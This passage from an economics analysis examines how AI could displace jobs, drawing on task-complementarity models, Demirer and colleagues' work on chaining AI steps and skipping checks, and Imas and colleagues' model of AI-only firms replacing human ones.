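The drop from one worker to none also comes partly from assigning each task entirely to a person or a machine. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) models a task with two complementary sub-tasks, in which people and machines can share the work within each. While machines can do only one sub-task, adding machines raises wages and pushes labour's share of output towards 100%. Once machines can do both, further progress pushes labour's share towards zero. People and machines change from complements to substitutes, as in the O-ring case, but income shifts away from workers gradually as machines improve and accumulate. Complementary tasks can therefore explain why a trend that favours workers reverses, but they don't imply that the fall is quick.

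As an illustration, Growiec compares the nearly 145,300 people Kodak employed at its peak with the 15 who founded Instagram. The comparison is weak evidence because Instagram's users take the pictures themselves and its service replaced only part of what Kodak sold.

In the O-ring formula, excellent machines can also make up for a mediocre person, since 5m⁴ grows without limit as m rises. Under a stricter kind of complementarity, the weakest part limits total output. Autor cites a calculation by Jones and Tonetti in which infinitely productive AI takes over all software work, which makes up about 2% of US output. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, total output rises by only about 2%. By the same formula, automating tasks that make up 80% of a job's cost would raise its output at most fivefold, however good the machines became.

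When people and AI share a task, AI usually takes the easy cases. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a study of automating governance reviews, warns that the success rate on routine cases does not show whether the remaining cases take more work than average. If AI settles 90% of insurance claims but the other 10% used to take 40% of the handlers' time, it saves only 60% of their time. These exceptions could keep people in the job even when AI appears able to do every task in it.

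### Counting the jobs that no longer need anyone

In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) extend the analysis from one job to many by setting aside quality and counting tasks. Let β be the share of all tasks that AI can do, and let τ be the number of core tasks in a job, all of which AI must be able to do before the job no longer needs a person. If the tasks are independent, the probability that AI can do all of them is β^τ.

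With ten core tasks per job, about 35% of jobs are fully automatable when β is 90%, 60% when it is 95% and 90% when it is 99%. If employers abolish each job as soon as AI can do all of it, β has to rise from about 79% to 99% for the number of jobs to fall from 90% to 10% of the original total. With one task per job, β would have to rise from 10% to 90%. If β rises by two percentage points a year, the fall takes 40 years with one task per job, about ten years with ten core tasks and three and a half years with 30.

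Edhan and Hellman show that, close to full automation, the share of jobs still needing a person is roughly the average number of core tasks per job times 1 − β, the share of tasks beyond AI's reach. The pace of job loss at that stage therefore depends heavily on how quickly AI masters the last few per cent of tasks. If the share beyond its reach halves every two years, the number of remaining jobs eventually does too. They also show that average income in the surviving jobs can hold steady or rise while total labour income shrinks towards zero, so anyone tracking only the pay of people still in work could miss the decline.

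The curve looks different if jobs vary in size or if their tasks are correlated. Each column below shows the share of jobs that AI could do completely.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Ten independent tasks in every job | Half the jobs have 2 tasks and half have 18 | In half the jobs, AI masters all ten tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 90% | 35% | 48% | 62% |
| 95% | 60% | 65% | 77% |
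| 99% | 90% | 91% | 95% |

Job losses start earlier and build more gradually when jobs differ in their number of tasks, because AI can take over the jobs with few tasks first. The decline is also more gradual when AI's ability to do one task in a job is correlated with its ability to do the others. If the same AI skill covers every task in a job, no last task remains to keep someone employed. If this is true of all jobs, the share of jobs AI can do completely equals β, and the curve becomes a straight line.

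Correlation across jobs can have the opposite effect. Suppose every job has nine ordinary tasks and one coordination task, and AI masters the ordinary ones first. At β = 0.90, it could do none of the jobs completely, whereas it could do 35% of them if the tasks were independent. If AI then learned to coordinate in every job at once, it could do all of them. This is the extreme case of the rival claim, which requires nearly every job to have the same last bottleneck and a single advance to remove it.

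These calculations aren't forecasts, because their results depend heavily on how many core tasks a typical job has, and nobody has established that number.

### Which bottleneck comes last

The O-ring argument treats coordination like any other task. The five tasks in the example are interchangeable, so any of them could be the last one left to a person. In a real job, the last one will be the task at which AI does worst compared with a person who can give it their full attention, or one that law or custom reserves for people.

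The task that keeps truck drivers employed is probably driving. Imas notes that roughly 3 million Americans drive trucks for a living and that, on long-haul routes, other people handle most of the logistics and loading. An AI agent that coordinated perfectly would not replace the driver, but a reliable self-driving truck would. Imas contrasts this with management consultants, who have at least seven or eight complementary tasks, including coordinating a team and managing client relationships. AI could take over the team coordination, and clients might still want a consultant they trust. Gans expects judgment to remain a bottleneck in professional services, medicine and management, and thinks displacement may be more direct in clerical work.

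*The Orchestration Gap* (2026) compares eight industries whose workflows are about equally fragmented and finds that they differ mainly in which friction holds automation back. Where friction is low, as in handling logistics exceptions, good coordination is nearly enough for AI to start doing low-risk subtasks on its own. In other industries, coordination has to be combined with other guarantees. The researchers grouped the industries by qualitative judgment, so the grouping is a reasoned guess about where coordination matters most.

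Even a few other obstacles greatly reduce the effect of automating coordination. Suppose AI learns to coordinate in every job at once, and physical work, customers' trust and legal sign-off each remain an obstacle in only 20% of jobs. If those obstacles are independent, only about 51% of jobs are free of all three. The share is probably higher in practice, because many office jobs involve no physical work, no licence and no customers who care whom they deal with. Coordination is most likely to be the last bottleneck in those jobs.

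In other jobs, the last bottleneck may be cost. *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation*, a self-described light thought exercise, points out that AI able to outperform people at all cognitive and physical work would not necessarily be cheaper than human workers.

The obstacles also differ in how much work they leave. Driving occupies a person for the whole trip, so it could keep many people employed, but a required signature takes little time and would keep only a few claims handlers in work.

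The last obstacle to automation would probably also disappear at different times in different occupations, because robots have to be built, customers' habits change slowly, and each profession has its own rules. That would spread job losses across the economy over many years, but losses within a single occupation could still be sudden. If AI could already do everything in a licensed profession except sign documents, a change in the law could remove, in a single day, the last reason to employ most of its members, even if AI had become no better at coordination.

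## How AI takes over connected steps together

The O-ring calculations treat a job's tasks as unordered. But in most jobs one task feeds into the next, and when AI does only some of them, a person has to do the coordination work of checking each result and passing it on. Demirer and colleagues model what happens when AI becomes reliable enough for a firm to drop the checks between steps.

### Checking once instead of five times

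Their example is a data scientist whose job has five steps: defining the business question, finding the data, building the analysis, drafting a report and presenting the findings. A step is manual if a person does it without AI, augmented if AI does it and a person checks the result, and automated if its output goes unchecked into another AI step. Suppose AI finds the data, builds the analysis and drafts the report, and the data scientist reads only the report. These three steps form a chain in which the first two are automated and the third is augmented.

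When AI fails, the person asks it to try again. If a check takes t hours and AI succeeds with probability q, a single augmented step takes t/q hours of human time on average. A chain succeeds only if every step in it does, so its probabilities multiply, as in O-ring production:

human time for a chain = t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Here t is the time needed to check the final result. A longer chain fails more often, but each attempt still needs only one check.

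Suppose each of the five steps takes a person one hour by hand, each check takes half an hour, and AI succeeds at every step with the same probability q. Checking every step takes a person 2.5/q hours on average, and checking only the end takes 0.5/q⁵. The two are equal when q⁴ is one fifth, or q is about 0.67, and each then takes about 3.7 hours. Below that success rate, repeated checks of failed chains take more time than skipping the intermediate checks saves.

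A firm can also use shorter chains. The right-hand columns of the table show the best of all possible arrangements.

| Success rate per step | Hours, checking every step | Hours, checking only the end | Best arrangement | Hours, best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 16.0 | All by hand | 5.0 |
| 60% | 4.2 | 6.4 | Two chains of two, one single step | 3.6 |
| 67% | 3.7 | 3.7 | A chain of two and a chain of three | 2.8 |
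| 70% | 3.6 | 3.0 | A chain of two and a chain of three | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.1 | 1.5 | One chain of five | 1.5 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 0.8 | One chain of five | 0.8 |
| 100% | 2.5 | 0.5 | One chain of five | 0.5 |

The single chain becomes the best choice at a success rate of about 75%. Even with perfect AI, the person spends half an hour on the final check. If demand for the work is fixed, an employer that once needed 100 data scientists then needs ten, and none of them does any of the original five steps.

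### The cost of checking

This calculation assumes that a check takes half an hour and that checking the result of five steps takes no longer than checking the last step alone. If checking the combined result took two and a half hours, as long as five separate checks, the chain would take 2.5/q⁵ hours and could never be faster than checking every step. Demirer and colleagues accept that longer chains may take longer to check. They point out that adding a step is still worthwhile if the extra checking takes less time than the step would take on its own.

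Chaining can also make AI useful where checking is slow. If a check took an hour, as long as doing a step by hand, AI would save no time on a single step. But if AI gets each step right with probability q, a three-step chain checked only at the end would take 1/q³ hours on average. That is less than the three hours needed by hand once q is above about 69%.

The model also assumes that a check always catches a failure and that every new attempt has the same chance of success. Both assumptions favour long chains. Someone reading a polished report may not notice that AI took the figures from the wrong database, and an AI that misreads a company's old records will probably misread them again when it retries. If a person has to redo the failed step, or the whole chain, by hand, then at a success rate of 80% checking every step takes 3.5 hours and checking only the end takes about 3.9. The five-step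 chain becomes faster only at a success rate of about 85%, compared with 67% when retries work.

### Why AI may get a step that people do better

Demirer and colleagues show that the best worker for a step can depend on the steps around it. The numbers below come from one of their examples, applied to the data scientist's three middle steps.

| Step | Minutes by hand | Minutes per check | AI success rate |
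|---|---|---|---|
| Find the data | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Build the analysis | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Draft the report | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is considered separately, the person should find the data and build the analysis, and AI should draft the report, which takes 35.4 minutes of human time. If AI does all three steps and the person checks only the report, the average human time is 15.6 minutes, even though about three in four attempts fail.

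AI is much worse than the person at building the analysis, and having it do only the analysis and the report would waste time. Having it find the data too saves time, because the person no longer spends 25 minutes on that step. But AI can find the data without a separate check only if it also does the next step. Demirer and colleagues prove that, however much better a person is at a step, the right neighbouring steps would make it cheaper to give that step to AI.

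In *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*, Burnham quotes Peyman Shahidi, one of the researchers behind the model, as saying that when one step is very hard for AI, "that single task is going to undermine the entire operation". How hard the step must be to do that depends on how much the chain saves. In this example, AI should do the analysis as long as it succeeds more than about 12% of the time. Judged by an exposure score, the analysis would probably look safe from AI.

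### Why scattered steps yield less

A job can also have many steps that suit AI and still gain little from using it. In another example, a job has four steps, and AI succeeds 70% of the time at two of them and usually fails at the other two. The first two each take eight minutes by hand and six minutes to check. The other two take six minutes by hand.

If the steps better suited to AI alternate with the others, the firm uses no AI at all. Having AI do one of the better-suited steps would take 8.6 minutes of checking on average, compared with eight minutes by hand, so the person does everything in 28 minutes. If the two better-suited steps are next to each other, AI can do both as a chain in 12.2 minutes instead of 16, and the total falls to 24.2. An exposure score would be the same in both cases because the steps are the same.

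Demirer and colleagues measure this property of a workflow with a fragmentation index. They set the time for one check to 1 and imagine knowing in advance which steps AI would get right on its first attempt. Each unbroken run of successes costs one check. Each failed step costs either the time to do it by hand or the average time to get it from AI alone, whichever is lower. The index is the expected total. If every step takes at least as long by hand as one check, it equals:

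index = Σ(1 − qᵢ) × min(mᵢ, 1/qᵢ) + Σqᵢ − Σqᵢ₋₁qᵢ

Here mᵢ is the time step i takes by hand. Only the last term depends on the order of the steps, and it lowers the index when reliable steps are next to each other. Suppose there are four steps that each take five units of time by hand, two with a success rate of 90% and two with 10%. The index is 10.3 if the reliable steps come first and 11.0 if reliable and unreliable steps alternate. The lowest achievable human times for these two orders are 11.2 and 12.2, so the index tracks them well in this example.

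The general guarantee is much looser. Under the same condition, the index is always between a quarter and five quarters of the lowest achievable time, so of two workflows with the same index, one could need up to five times as much human time as the other.

### Sudden reorganisation without sudden job loss

If a firm can only check every step or check the end, it drops four of its five checks when the success rate passes 67%. The data scientist's day then looks completely different, but each product still takes about 3.7 hours of work. Further progress saves more time after the switch. A one-point rise in the success rate saves about three minutes just below 67% and about 17 minutes just above it, or five times as much. If the firm can also use shorter chains of steps between checks, the final switch comes at 75%. Each product takes about two hours of work on either side of that switch, and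 the time saved per point only doubles.

Demirer and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Human time is the only cost in their short-run model, so a firm changes its arrangement exactly when the old and new arrangements need the same number of hours. The switch therefore causes no sudden drop in hours, though hours can fall faster afterward.

Hours can still fall quickly without a sudden break at a threshold. With the best arrangement, they drop by 69% as AI's success rate rises from 50% to 80%. If AI made that progress in two years and demand didn't grow, most of the jobs could disappear in that time.

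Human work can itself fall abruptly when the firm has other costs, such as computing. Demirer and colleagues treat additional AI attempts as free, as they would be under a flat subscription. If each attempt at a step instead costs as much as 15 minutes of the data scientist's pay, the firm leaves all the work to the person until the success rate reaches 71%. At that point a chain of two steps succeeds half the time, so it needs two attempts on average. Each attempt takes half an hour of checking and costs the equivalent of another half hour in computing. The two attempts together cost two hours' pay, the same as doing both steps by hand, but only one hour of it is human work. If the firm makes two such chains and leaves the fifth step alone, human work falls from five hours to three at once, with no change in total cost.

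Differences in wages can have a similar effect. The February 2026 version of Demirer and colleagues' paper gives an example with a skilled worker who earns 5 an hour and a less skilled worker who earns 2. The skilled worker spends an hour on a difficult step and another hour handing it over. The less skilled worker supervises AI on a long, easy step. When AI's success rate on the easy step reaches about 77%, the firm has AI do both steps in sequence and the less skilled worker check the result. The cost is about 12.6 before and after the change. The skilled worker's time falls from two hours to zero, while the less skilled worker's rises from 1.3 hours to 6.3 because most attempts fail at first. The skilled occupation loses all its work in that firm at once, even though total hours nearly double.

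The example assumes that someone without the skills for the difficult step can tell whether AI did it properly. That seems doubtful for a lot of professional work, and where the assumption is false, the skilled worker still has to do at least the checking.

Redrawing jobs can also abruptly increase the labour a firm uses. Demirer and colleagues give an example of three tasks in which one worker does the first two, because handing work from one task to the other would take three hours of an expensive worker's time. In their example, once AI has cut the skill needed for the first task by a third, the handover is cheap enough for the firm to prefer three specialised jobs to two broader ones, and paid hours rise from 5.5 to 8.5.

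Another reason for jumps is that employers usually add or cut whole jobs rather than hours. A firm with two full-time data scientists and no other use for their time saves nothing when each has an hour to spare. At a success rate of about 70%, the work for each product has halved, so one person can do all of it and the firm can cut the other job. A firm with a single data scientist may keep that person much longer, unless somebody else can take over the checking.

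Reorganising also costs money. Burnham reports Shahidi's view that the costs of adopting AI outweigh the gains until a firm reaches a threshold. If a firm has been checking every step and doesn't reorganise until the success rate is 80%, the human time it needs drops from 3.1 hours to 1.5 at once. Delay can therefore cause sudden job loss in a firm even when AI improves smoothly and human time is the firm's only running cost.

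### Evidence from early use of AI

Demirer and colleagues test three predictions: that people use AI for runs of neighbouring steps, that they are more likely to use it for a step if they also use it for the steps next to it, and that they use it less when the steps it can do are scattered. O*NET does not record the order of tasks, so they had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, put the tasks of 872 occupations into a plausible sequence. Their exposure ratings come from the human raters in the study by Eloundou and colleagues. Their data on actual use come from Anthropic's Economic Index, which matches millions of conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks. On these measures, 44% of tasks are exposed and people use AI for 13%.

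They also used 525 groups of business processes from the American Productivity & Quality Center (APQC), whose member working groups list steps in the order people perform them. These lists contain no information about AI, so the researchers gave each step the AI data for the O*NET task with the most similar wording. Only 15% of the steps had a close enough match, and the researchers treated the rest as neither exposed to AI nor done with it.

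In the occupations, runs of AI-assisted steps average 1.45 steps, which is longer than when each occupation's tasks are randomly reshuffled. In the APQC processes, the average is 1.16, compared with 1.09 after reshuffling. The clustering is real but slight, and most runs are a single step. The data also don't show whether anyone skipped a check, because two neighbouring steps count as a run even if different people used Claude for them and read every result.

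The second test compares similar tasks in different occupations. A task is about 11 percentage points more likely to be AI-assisted if the task just before it is, and likewise for the task just after it. These associations shrink to between four and six points when the comparison is limited to the same family of occupations or the same type of activity. In those narrower comparisons, tasks two places away make no clear difference. Five points is a lot when people use AI for only 13% of tasks, but the drop suggests that around half of the original association came from differences between kinds of work. When the researchers looked only at tasks that people mostly delegate to Claude, which is closer to automation, the associations were smaller and often statistically insignificant.

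Results on the third prediction are mixed. Among APQC processes with the same level of exposure, a one-standard-deviation increase in fragmentation is associated with a share of steps done with AI that is 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower. The estimate depends heavily on how similar two descriptions must be to count as a match, ranging from −0.11 to −0.63 across the cutoffs tried. Across occupations, the estimates range from −0.01 to −0.09, and none is statistically distinguishable from zero. Demirer and colleagues reported a substantial effect across occupations in February but no longer find one in the October version.

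The occupational results all depend on the task order that GPT-5-mini chose. Ten differently worded prompts gave similar findings. The researchers also gave the model shuffled steps from 345 APQC processes, and it put 70% of adjacent pairs in the right order, compared with 50% expected from guessing. On records of real work from eight sources, including hospital sepsis care and loan applications, it got 68% right. Random ordering mistakes would tend to hide a link between neighbouring steps, but a tendency to place similar tasks side by side could create a false one. The APQC data guard against this in the tests of run length and fragmentation, but they contain too few comparable steps to repeat the neighbour test.

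Another check removed tasks that workers rarely perform. The neighbour effect almost always stayed positive, but run lengths differed clearly from chance in only four of the twelve reduced samples, partly because those samples were small.

Demirer and colleagues call their findings associations, not causal effects. Correlations from early adoption can show that people use AI in roughly the places where chaining would be useful, but not that they do so because it reduces checking. Writing tasks often sit next to other writing tasks, and someone who has Claude open for one step may keep using it for the next. A single snapshot also can't reveal a threshold, and these data don't measure hours or jobs. Records of the same workflows before and after a big improvement in AI would be a better test, especially if they showed whether several neighbouring steps moved to AI together and whether people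 stopped checking the results in between.

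## How firms run by AI agents could displace firms that employ people

Demirer and colleagues ask how one firm would rearrange a job as AI improves. But a firm that keeps its staff can still lose its customers to a competitor that employs nobody, and then all its workers lose their jobs at once. *Organizing Intelligence*, published by Imas and colleagues in October 2026, gives the fullest formal model of this possibility. All three researchers work at Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, though they write that the paper expresses their own views and is not a corporate forecast. *The Economics of Intelligence*, a companion essay by Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), argues that testing one AI model working alone is too narrow, because the economy changes when agents can coordinate well enough to run organisations.

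The model starts from a question the economist Ronald Coase asked in 1937. If organising work inside a firm saves money, why doesn't one giant firm employ everyone? Coase's answer, as the business school IMD summarises it, is that a firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out through the market. Imas and colleagues focus on why the internal cost rises. People have limited attention, details get lost at handoffs, and employees look after their own careers. Copies of one AI model might escape these limits because they could pass on their complete working state and pursue the same objective. So far this is only a possibility, because current teams of agents coordinate badly.

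### Competence and coordination

In the model's main worked example, firms need two skills, coding and writing. Competence, L, which raises output at every firm size, is the harmonic mean of the members' average scores:

L = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

A worker who scores 9 at one skill and 1 at the other has a competence of 1.8, well below the ordinary average of 5, because the weaker skill limits output.

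Coordination, y\*, affects output through the number of members, m, who can be people or AI copies:

output per member = L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^y\* × 1/(1+m)

The exponential term is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly and then levels off. The next term is what each member gains by building on colleagues' work, and the last is the cost of splitting attention among them. The constant φ, which is 1.75 here, sets how much a firm gains from dividing work. If y\* is below 1, the attention cost eventually outweighs the gains, and output per member peaks at the firm's best size:

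m\* = φ/(1 − y\*) − 1

L does not appear in this formula, so a more competent workforce makes a firm more productive without making it larger. The table applies the formulas at several levels of coordination, with competence set to 1.

| Coordination | Best size | Output per member at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.85 | 11 | 3.4 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |
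| 0.999 | 1,749 | 5.7 |

As coordination rises from 0.95 to 0.999, the best firm size grows about fiftyfold, but output per member rises by only a quarter. Above 1 there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per member. Imas and colleagues call such AI "supercooperative". Just above 1, the gain from size builds slowly, and at 1.01 making a large firm a thousand times larger adds only about 7% to output per member.

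They concede that this formula is a little "ad hoc", but their general results rest on weaker assumptions about how output varies with size. Those results still reduce a whole organisation's coordination to one number and leave out its hierarchy. In the worked example, that number is the average of the members' scores, so one excellent manager in a firm of a hundred barely raises it.

### Fourteen workers before AI

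The example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, writers score the reverse, and both score 0.75 at coordination. Coordinators score 1 at each task but 0.97 at coordination. Anyone can leave production for an outside option worth 0.25, in units where running one AI copy costs 1. Firms can sell any quantity at 0.30 in a large market, which the paper calls the deep market. They can also sell in a niche market, where the price falls to zero once 200 units are on sale.

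Six coders in one firm make 5.0 units each and earn 1.49. When writers join the economy, two mixed teams of six form. Each team has a competence of 5, and its members make 13.8 units each and earn 4.13. The coders' pay nearly triples although they are no better at coding. Imas and colleagues call this gain from combining people with uneven skills "mosaic intelligence". Because of it, a team of people can outperform an AI that beats each member individually.

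A coordinator working alone would earn 0.70, less than anyone else. Adding a coordinator to a team of six raises the firm's output from 82.7 to 91.0, and the coordinator earns 2.41. Good managers are similarly valuable, though they may be worse than their staff at every task a test would measure.

Mosaic intelligence protects people more when their skills are more uneven. If each specialist scored 6 and 4 instead of 9 and 1, a mixed team would still have a competence of 5, but a specialist alone would have 4.8. An AI that matched a typical worker would then nearly match the best team. 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese trade-press article on the research, describes a test of 100 people in six fields, from mathematics to culture. Scores in one field barely predicted scores in another, and pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs. The weak correlation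 is surprising because intelligence testers have long found that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Real workforces are probably less lopsided than the coders and writers in the example.

### Four kinds of AI

Imas and colleagues then let firms rent any number of copies of one AI model. They define four regimes by whether the AI exceeds every person at both tasks and whether its coordination exceeds 1. "Minimal AGI", a weak form of artificial general intelligence, only matches the average person working alone. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) passes both thresholds and coordinates better than any person. The employment figures for coordinators in the last two rows come from 新智元.

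| Regime | AI task skills | AI coordination | Specialists | Coordinators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | All work, earning 4.15 | Both work, earning 2.41 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | All work, earning 2.90 | Both work, earning 1.30 |
| Supercompetent AI | Above 9 | 0.78 | All work, earning 0.39 | Both work, earning 0.48 |
| Supercooperative AI | At most 9 | Above 1 | All work | About half lose their jobs |
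| ASI | Above 9 | Above 1 | Still work, in the niche market | Both lose their jobs |

Minimal AGI competes poorly with human teams. An AI-only firm, which employs no people, works best with about seven copies. By the formula, each copy makes about 4.9 units, compared with 13.0 per member of a human team. Nobody loses a job, but firms can add copies without limit, so competition pushes the price of output down to an AI-only firm's cost per unit, about 0.20. People's pay falls with the price because their skills are no longer scarce.

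These pay figures can mislead because they are multiples of the cost of running one AI copy. A specialist's wage falls by 30% on this measure when minimal AGI arrives, but it still buys about 14 units of the product, as it did before. A coordinator's wage buys about six units, down from eight. How much worse off these workers are depends on what else they buy and whether AI has made that cheaper too.

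When AI becomes supercompetent, coordinators come to earn more than specialists, although their own pay falls from 1.30 to 0.48. They join AI firms, where very skilled AI copies coordinate only moderately well and so benefit greatly from someone who coordinates better. Once AI coordinates better than they do, coordinators lose this advantage and can offer only their weak task skills.

Human coordinators' pay can also rise in absolute terms for a while. In a separate example, AI's coordination skill rises from 0.95 to 1.02 and its task skills improve. Firms grow, and because larger firms value human coordinators more, the coordinators' pay rises until further AI progress brings it down. Their pay would have fallen throughout if firms had kept the same size and composition. Imas and colleagues call the difference between these two pay paths the reorganisation effect.

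No specialist loses a job in any of the four regimes, even under ASI. Everyone's outside option in the model is only 0.25, so specialists leave only if their pay falls very low. Imas and colleagues say that their ASI case describes an economy just past the threshold, and that they do not examine what happens to employment if ASI improves further.

### When job loss is gradual and when it is sudden

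To study job loss, they raise the outside option to 1, so that the lowest wage a person accepts equals the cost of one AI copy. They then trace two paths.

On the path with rising coordination, AI task skills stay at 4 while coordination climbs from 0.80 to 1.04. At first, all twelve specialists work in human-only firms. When coordination reaches about 0.85, AI-only firms become cheaper, the human-only firms disappear and specialist employment drops to zero. The loss is total because every specialist team is equally productive and has the same outside option.

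On the path with rising skills, AI coordination stays at 0.96 while both task skills climb from 3 to 3.4. People and AI copies work together in one firm that serves the niche market. The firm replaces people bit by bit, and specialist employment falls continuously from 4.58 to zero, which it reaches when skills are near 3.30. (The model allows fractions of a worker.)

Proposition 5 in the paper generalises the contrast to an economy with one type of human worker. Let λ be the share of a firm's members who are people, and ā(λ) the output per member of a firm with that share at its best size. The lowest wage workers will accept is w, and an AI copy costs r.

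If ā is strictly concave, a mixed firm makes more per member than the weighted average of a human-only firm and an AI-only firm. Employment, firm size and the human share then all change continuously as AI improves. People have lost all the jobs when:

1 + ā′(0)/ā(0) ≤ w/r

The left side is what the first person added to an AI-only firm would be worth, measured in AI copies.

If ā is strictly convex, a mixed firm makes less than that weighted average, so people and AI work in separate firms. Everyone has a job as long as:

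ā(0)/r < ā(1)/w

When AI becomes good or cheap enough to reverse the inequality, no firm employs people. The proposition assumes that firms can reach their best size within their market. In the convex case, it also assumes that AI-only firms are already operating, and the human wage is then r × ā(1)/ā(0), but never less than w.

Complementary skills make ā more concave, because workers on a mixed team make up for each other's weaknesses. ā becomes convex when one kind of worker is both more productive and better at coordinating, since adding more of that kind brings both advantages. Imas and colleagues give an example in which better AI coordination turns ā from concave to convex, and they note that unemployment could then rise slowly before a sudden spike.

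### How solid the contrast is

The two paths differ less than they appear to. By the paper's formulas, the firm at the start of the gradual path has about 11 members, of whom 4.58 are specialists. An AI-only firm with a coordination of 0.96 would ideally have 43 copies, but the niche market is far too small for their output. AI's advantage in coordination matters less in a small firm, so specialists are still worth employing for their higher task skills.

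Imas and colleagues start the path after the mixed firm has formed. The same formulas imply that, at slightly lower AI skills, human-only firms serve the niche market and employ about 11 specialists. When skills reach roughly 2.94, the mixed firm becomes cheaper and specialist employment immediately falls to a little over five. The gradual decline therefore follows a sudden one in the same economy. Even the gradual decline could count as abrupt job loss, because a 10% rise in task skills is enough to eliminate the remaining specialist jobs.

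The sudden change on the other path depends on a small difference in output. At the point where human-only firms disappear, a firm made up half of specialists and half of AI copies would produce only about 0.04% less per member than an all-human or all-AI firm. If working together brought even a slightly larger benefit, mixed firms would be viable and people could leave production more gradually. Whether firms of people compete with firms of AI or the two combine therefore depends on how much people and AI gain from working together, which nobody has measured in real organisations.

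### Cost parity comes before perfect coordination

新智元 puts the exact turning point for employment at 0.8521, which is also where the two costs cross in the formula, so the drop has little to do with the threshold at 1. At the turning point, AI-only firms prefer about 11 copies, so they are still small businesses. Their competence is 4, compared with 5 for a human team, and they compete by coordinating better. They don't need to coordinate better than the best human managers, who score 0.97 in the example.

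Better task skills could have the same effect. If coordination stayed at 0.80, raising AI's skills from 4 to about 4.5 would make the two kinds of firm equally cheap. In a similar case from Imas and colleagues, AI's coordination stays at 0.9999 while its skills rise from 1 to 1.2. By their formula, the human-only firms disappear when AI's skills reach about 1.08, which is still below the 1.1 of the people in those firms. In the fourteen-worker economy, a fall of about 11% in the cost of running a copy would also be enough, even if AI did not improve.

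Of these three factors, coordination has the most limited effect while it remains below 1. With φ at 1.75, output per copy cannot exceed about 5.75 times competence, just under twice its level at a coordination of 0.78. The formula sets no such ceiling on the gains from better skills or cheaper computing. The model therefore supports the claim that coordination could trigger abrupt job loss, but not the stronger claim that coordination is the only obstacle.

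The size of the outside option matters at least as much. Suppose it is 0.25 again and AI task skills are 4. As coordination rises from 0.80 towards 1, the specialists' wage falls from 1.13 to about 0.60, but none of them loses their job. With an outside option of 1, the same improvement in AI leaves all twelve out of work. A minimum wage, unemployment benefits or better jobs elsewhere would raise the lowest wage that people accept or that firms may pay. AI could therefore mainly cut pay in one country and mainly cut jobs in another, even if both have the same technology.

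On the sudden path, falling wages give some warning of job losses. When the outside option is 1, the specialists' wage falls from 1.13 to 1.00 as coordination rises from 0.80 to the turning point, and the jobs disappear only after that. In a note on the paper, Imas says one of its two main takeaways is that AI will probably affect wages before it affects market structure or employment. But an 11% fall is small compared with the loss that follows, and many other things change wages by that much. Employers also tend to avoid cutting the pay of existing staff, so the warning might appear only in starting salaries or not at all.

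Raising AI's coordination above 1 changes the size of firms more directly than the number of jobs. Imas and colleagues prove that when coordination is below 1, a market that grows without limit stays divided among many firms, each with a share that shrinks toward zero. Above 1, one firm ends up with almost all the output, though a few people can still work in small firms alongside it. In one of their examples, the human wage premium disappears as coordination crosses 1, but they caution that this sudden change describes an infinitely large market and may not occur in a finite one. They also expect regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts to stop a single firm from taking over in practice.

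### What the model leaves out

Some of the assumptions behind the scenarios in *Organizing Intelligence* probably make AI-only firms look weaker than they would be. The paper assumes that every copy of an AI has the same strengths and blind spots, so only people can form a mosaic of different strengths. A real firm could combine models from different developers. If one model scored 7 and 2 on two tasks and another scored 2 and 7, each would have a competence of 3.1 alone, but together they would have a competence of 4.5.

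Other assumptions probably favour AI. The single coordination score applies equally among copies of an AI and between AI and people, and it leaves out what people learn on the job. According to 新智元, Sol Messing of Google DeepMind argued that today's leading models cannot keep learning on the job because their weights are frozen, and that adding more information to their context tends to confuse them. Messing nevertheless praised the paper for changing the question from whether AI can pass the bar exam to whether it can run a law firm. The researchers also work at Google DeepMind, so Messing's assessment is not independent.

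The model also includes only the simplest form of competition, in which customers care about price and have no ties to a supplier they know. A firm that can undercut the whole industry replaces it at once, without having to build a reputation, obtain a licence or wait for contracts to end. Liability and customers' preference for dealing with people would give human-only firms some protection after AI-only firms became cheaper. And if AI cuts coordination costs inside existing organisations, as in Farach's model, employers could reorganise before newcomers arrive, making them harder to undercut.

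The model's most important limitation for predicting the speed of job loss is that it does not include time. It compares the economy before and after each improvement in AI, assuming that firms and workers have fully adjusted. A small increase in AI's coordination score cuts the number of specialists from twelve to zero, but that drop could take a month or twenty years. The model also assumes that workers who leave production receive their outside option immediately, so nobody spends time looking for another job.

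*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models displaced workers' search for jobs in other occupations as AI automates a growing share of cognitive work between 2026 and 2030. In its modest scenario, unemployment rises by only a tenth of a percentage point. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The difference between the scenarios comes largely from assumptions about how fast AI advances and how disruptive it is, which *Organizing Intelligence* leaves open.

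## Why sudden changes in firms may add up to slow or fast job loss

In the model by Imas and colleagues, every specialist loses their job at the same level of AI coordination because all the specialist teams are equally productive, whereas real employers differ. Telephone companies converted their exchanges to automatic switching one at a time, so operators' jobs disappeared over decades even though each exchange changed suddenly. How quickly an occupation declines depends on how far apart in time its workplaces switch, as well as on how each one changes.

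### How the spread of thresholds sets the pace

Suppose AI capability rises by v units a year, and each workplace replaces its staff in an occupation when capability reaches that workplace's own threshold. If the workplaces are equally large and their thresholds follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, then:

share of jobs left = 1 − Φ(vt/s)

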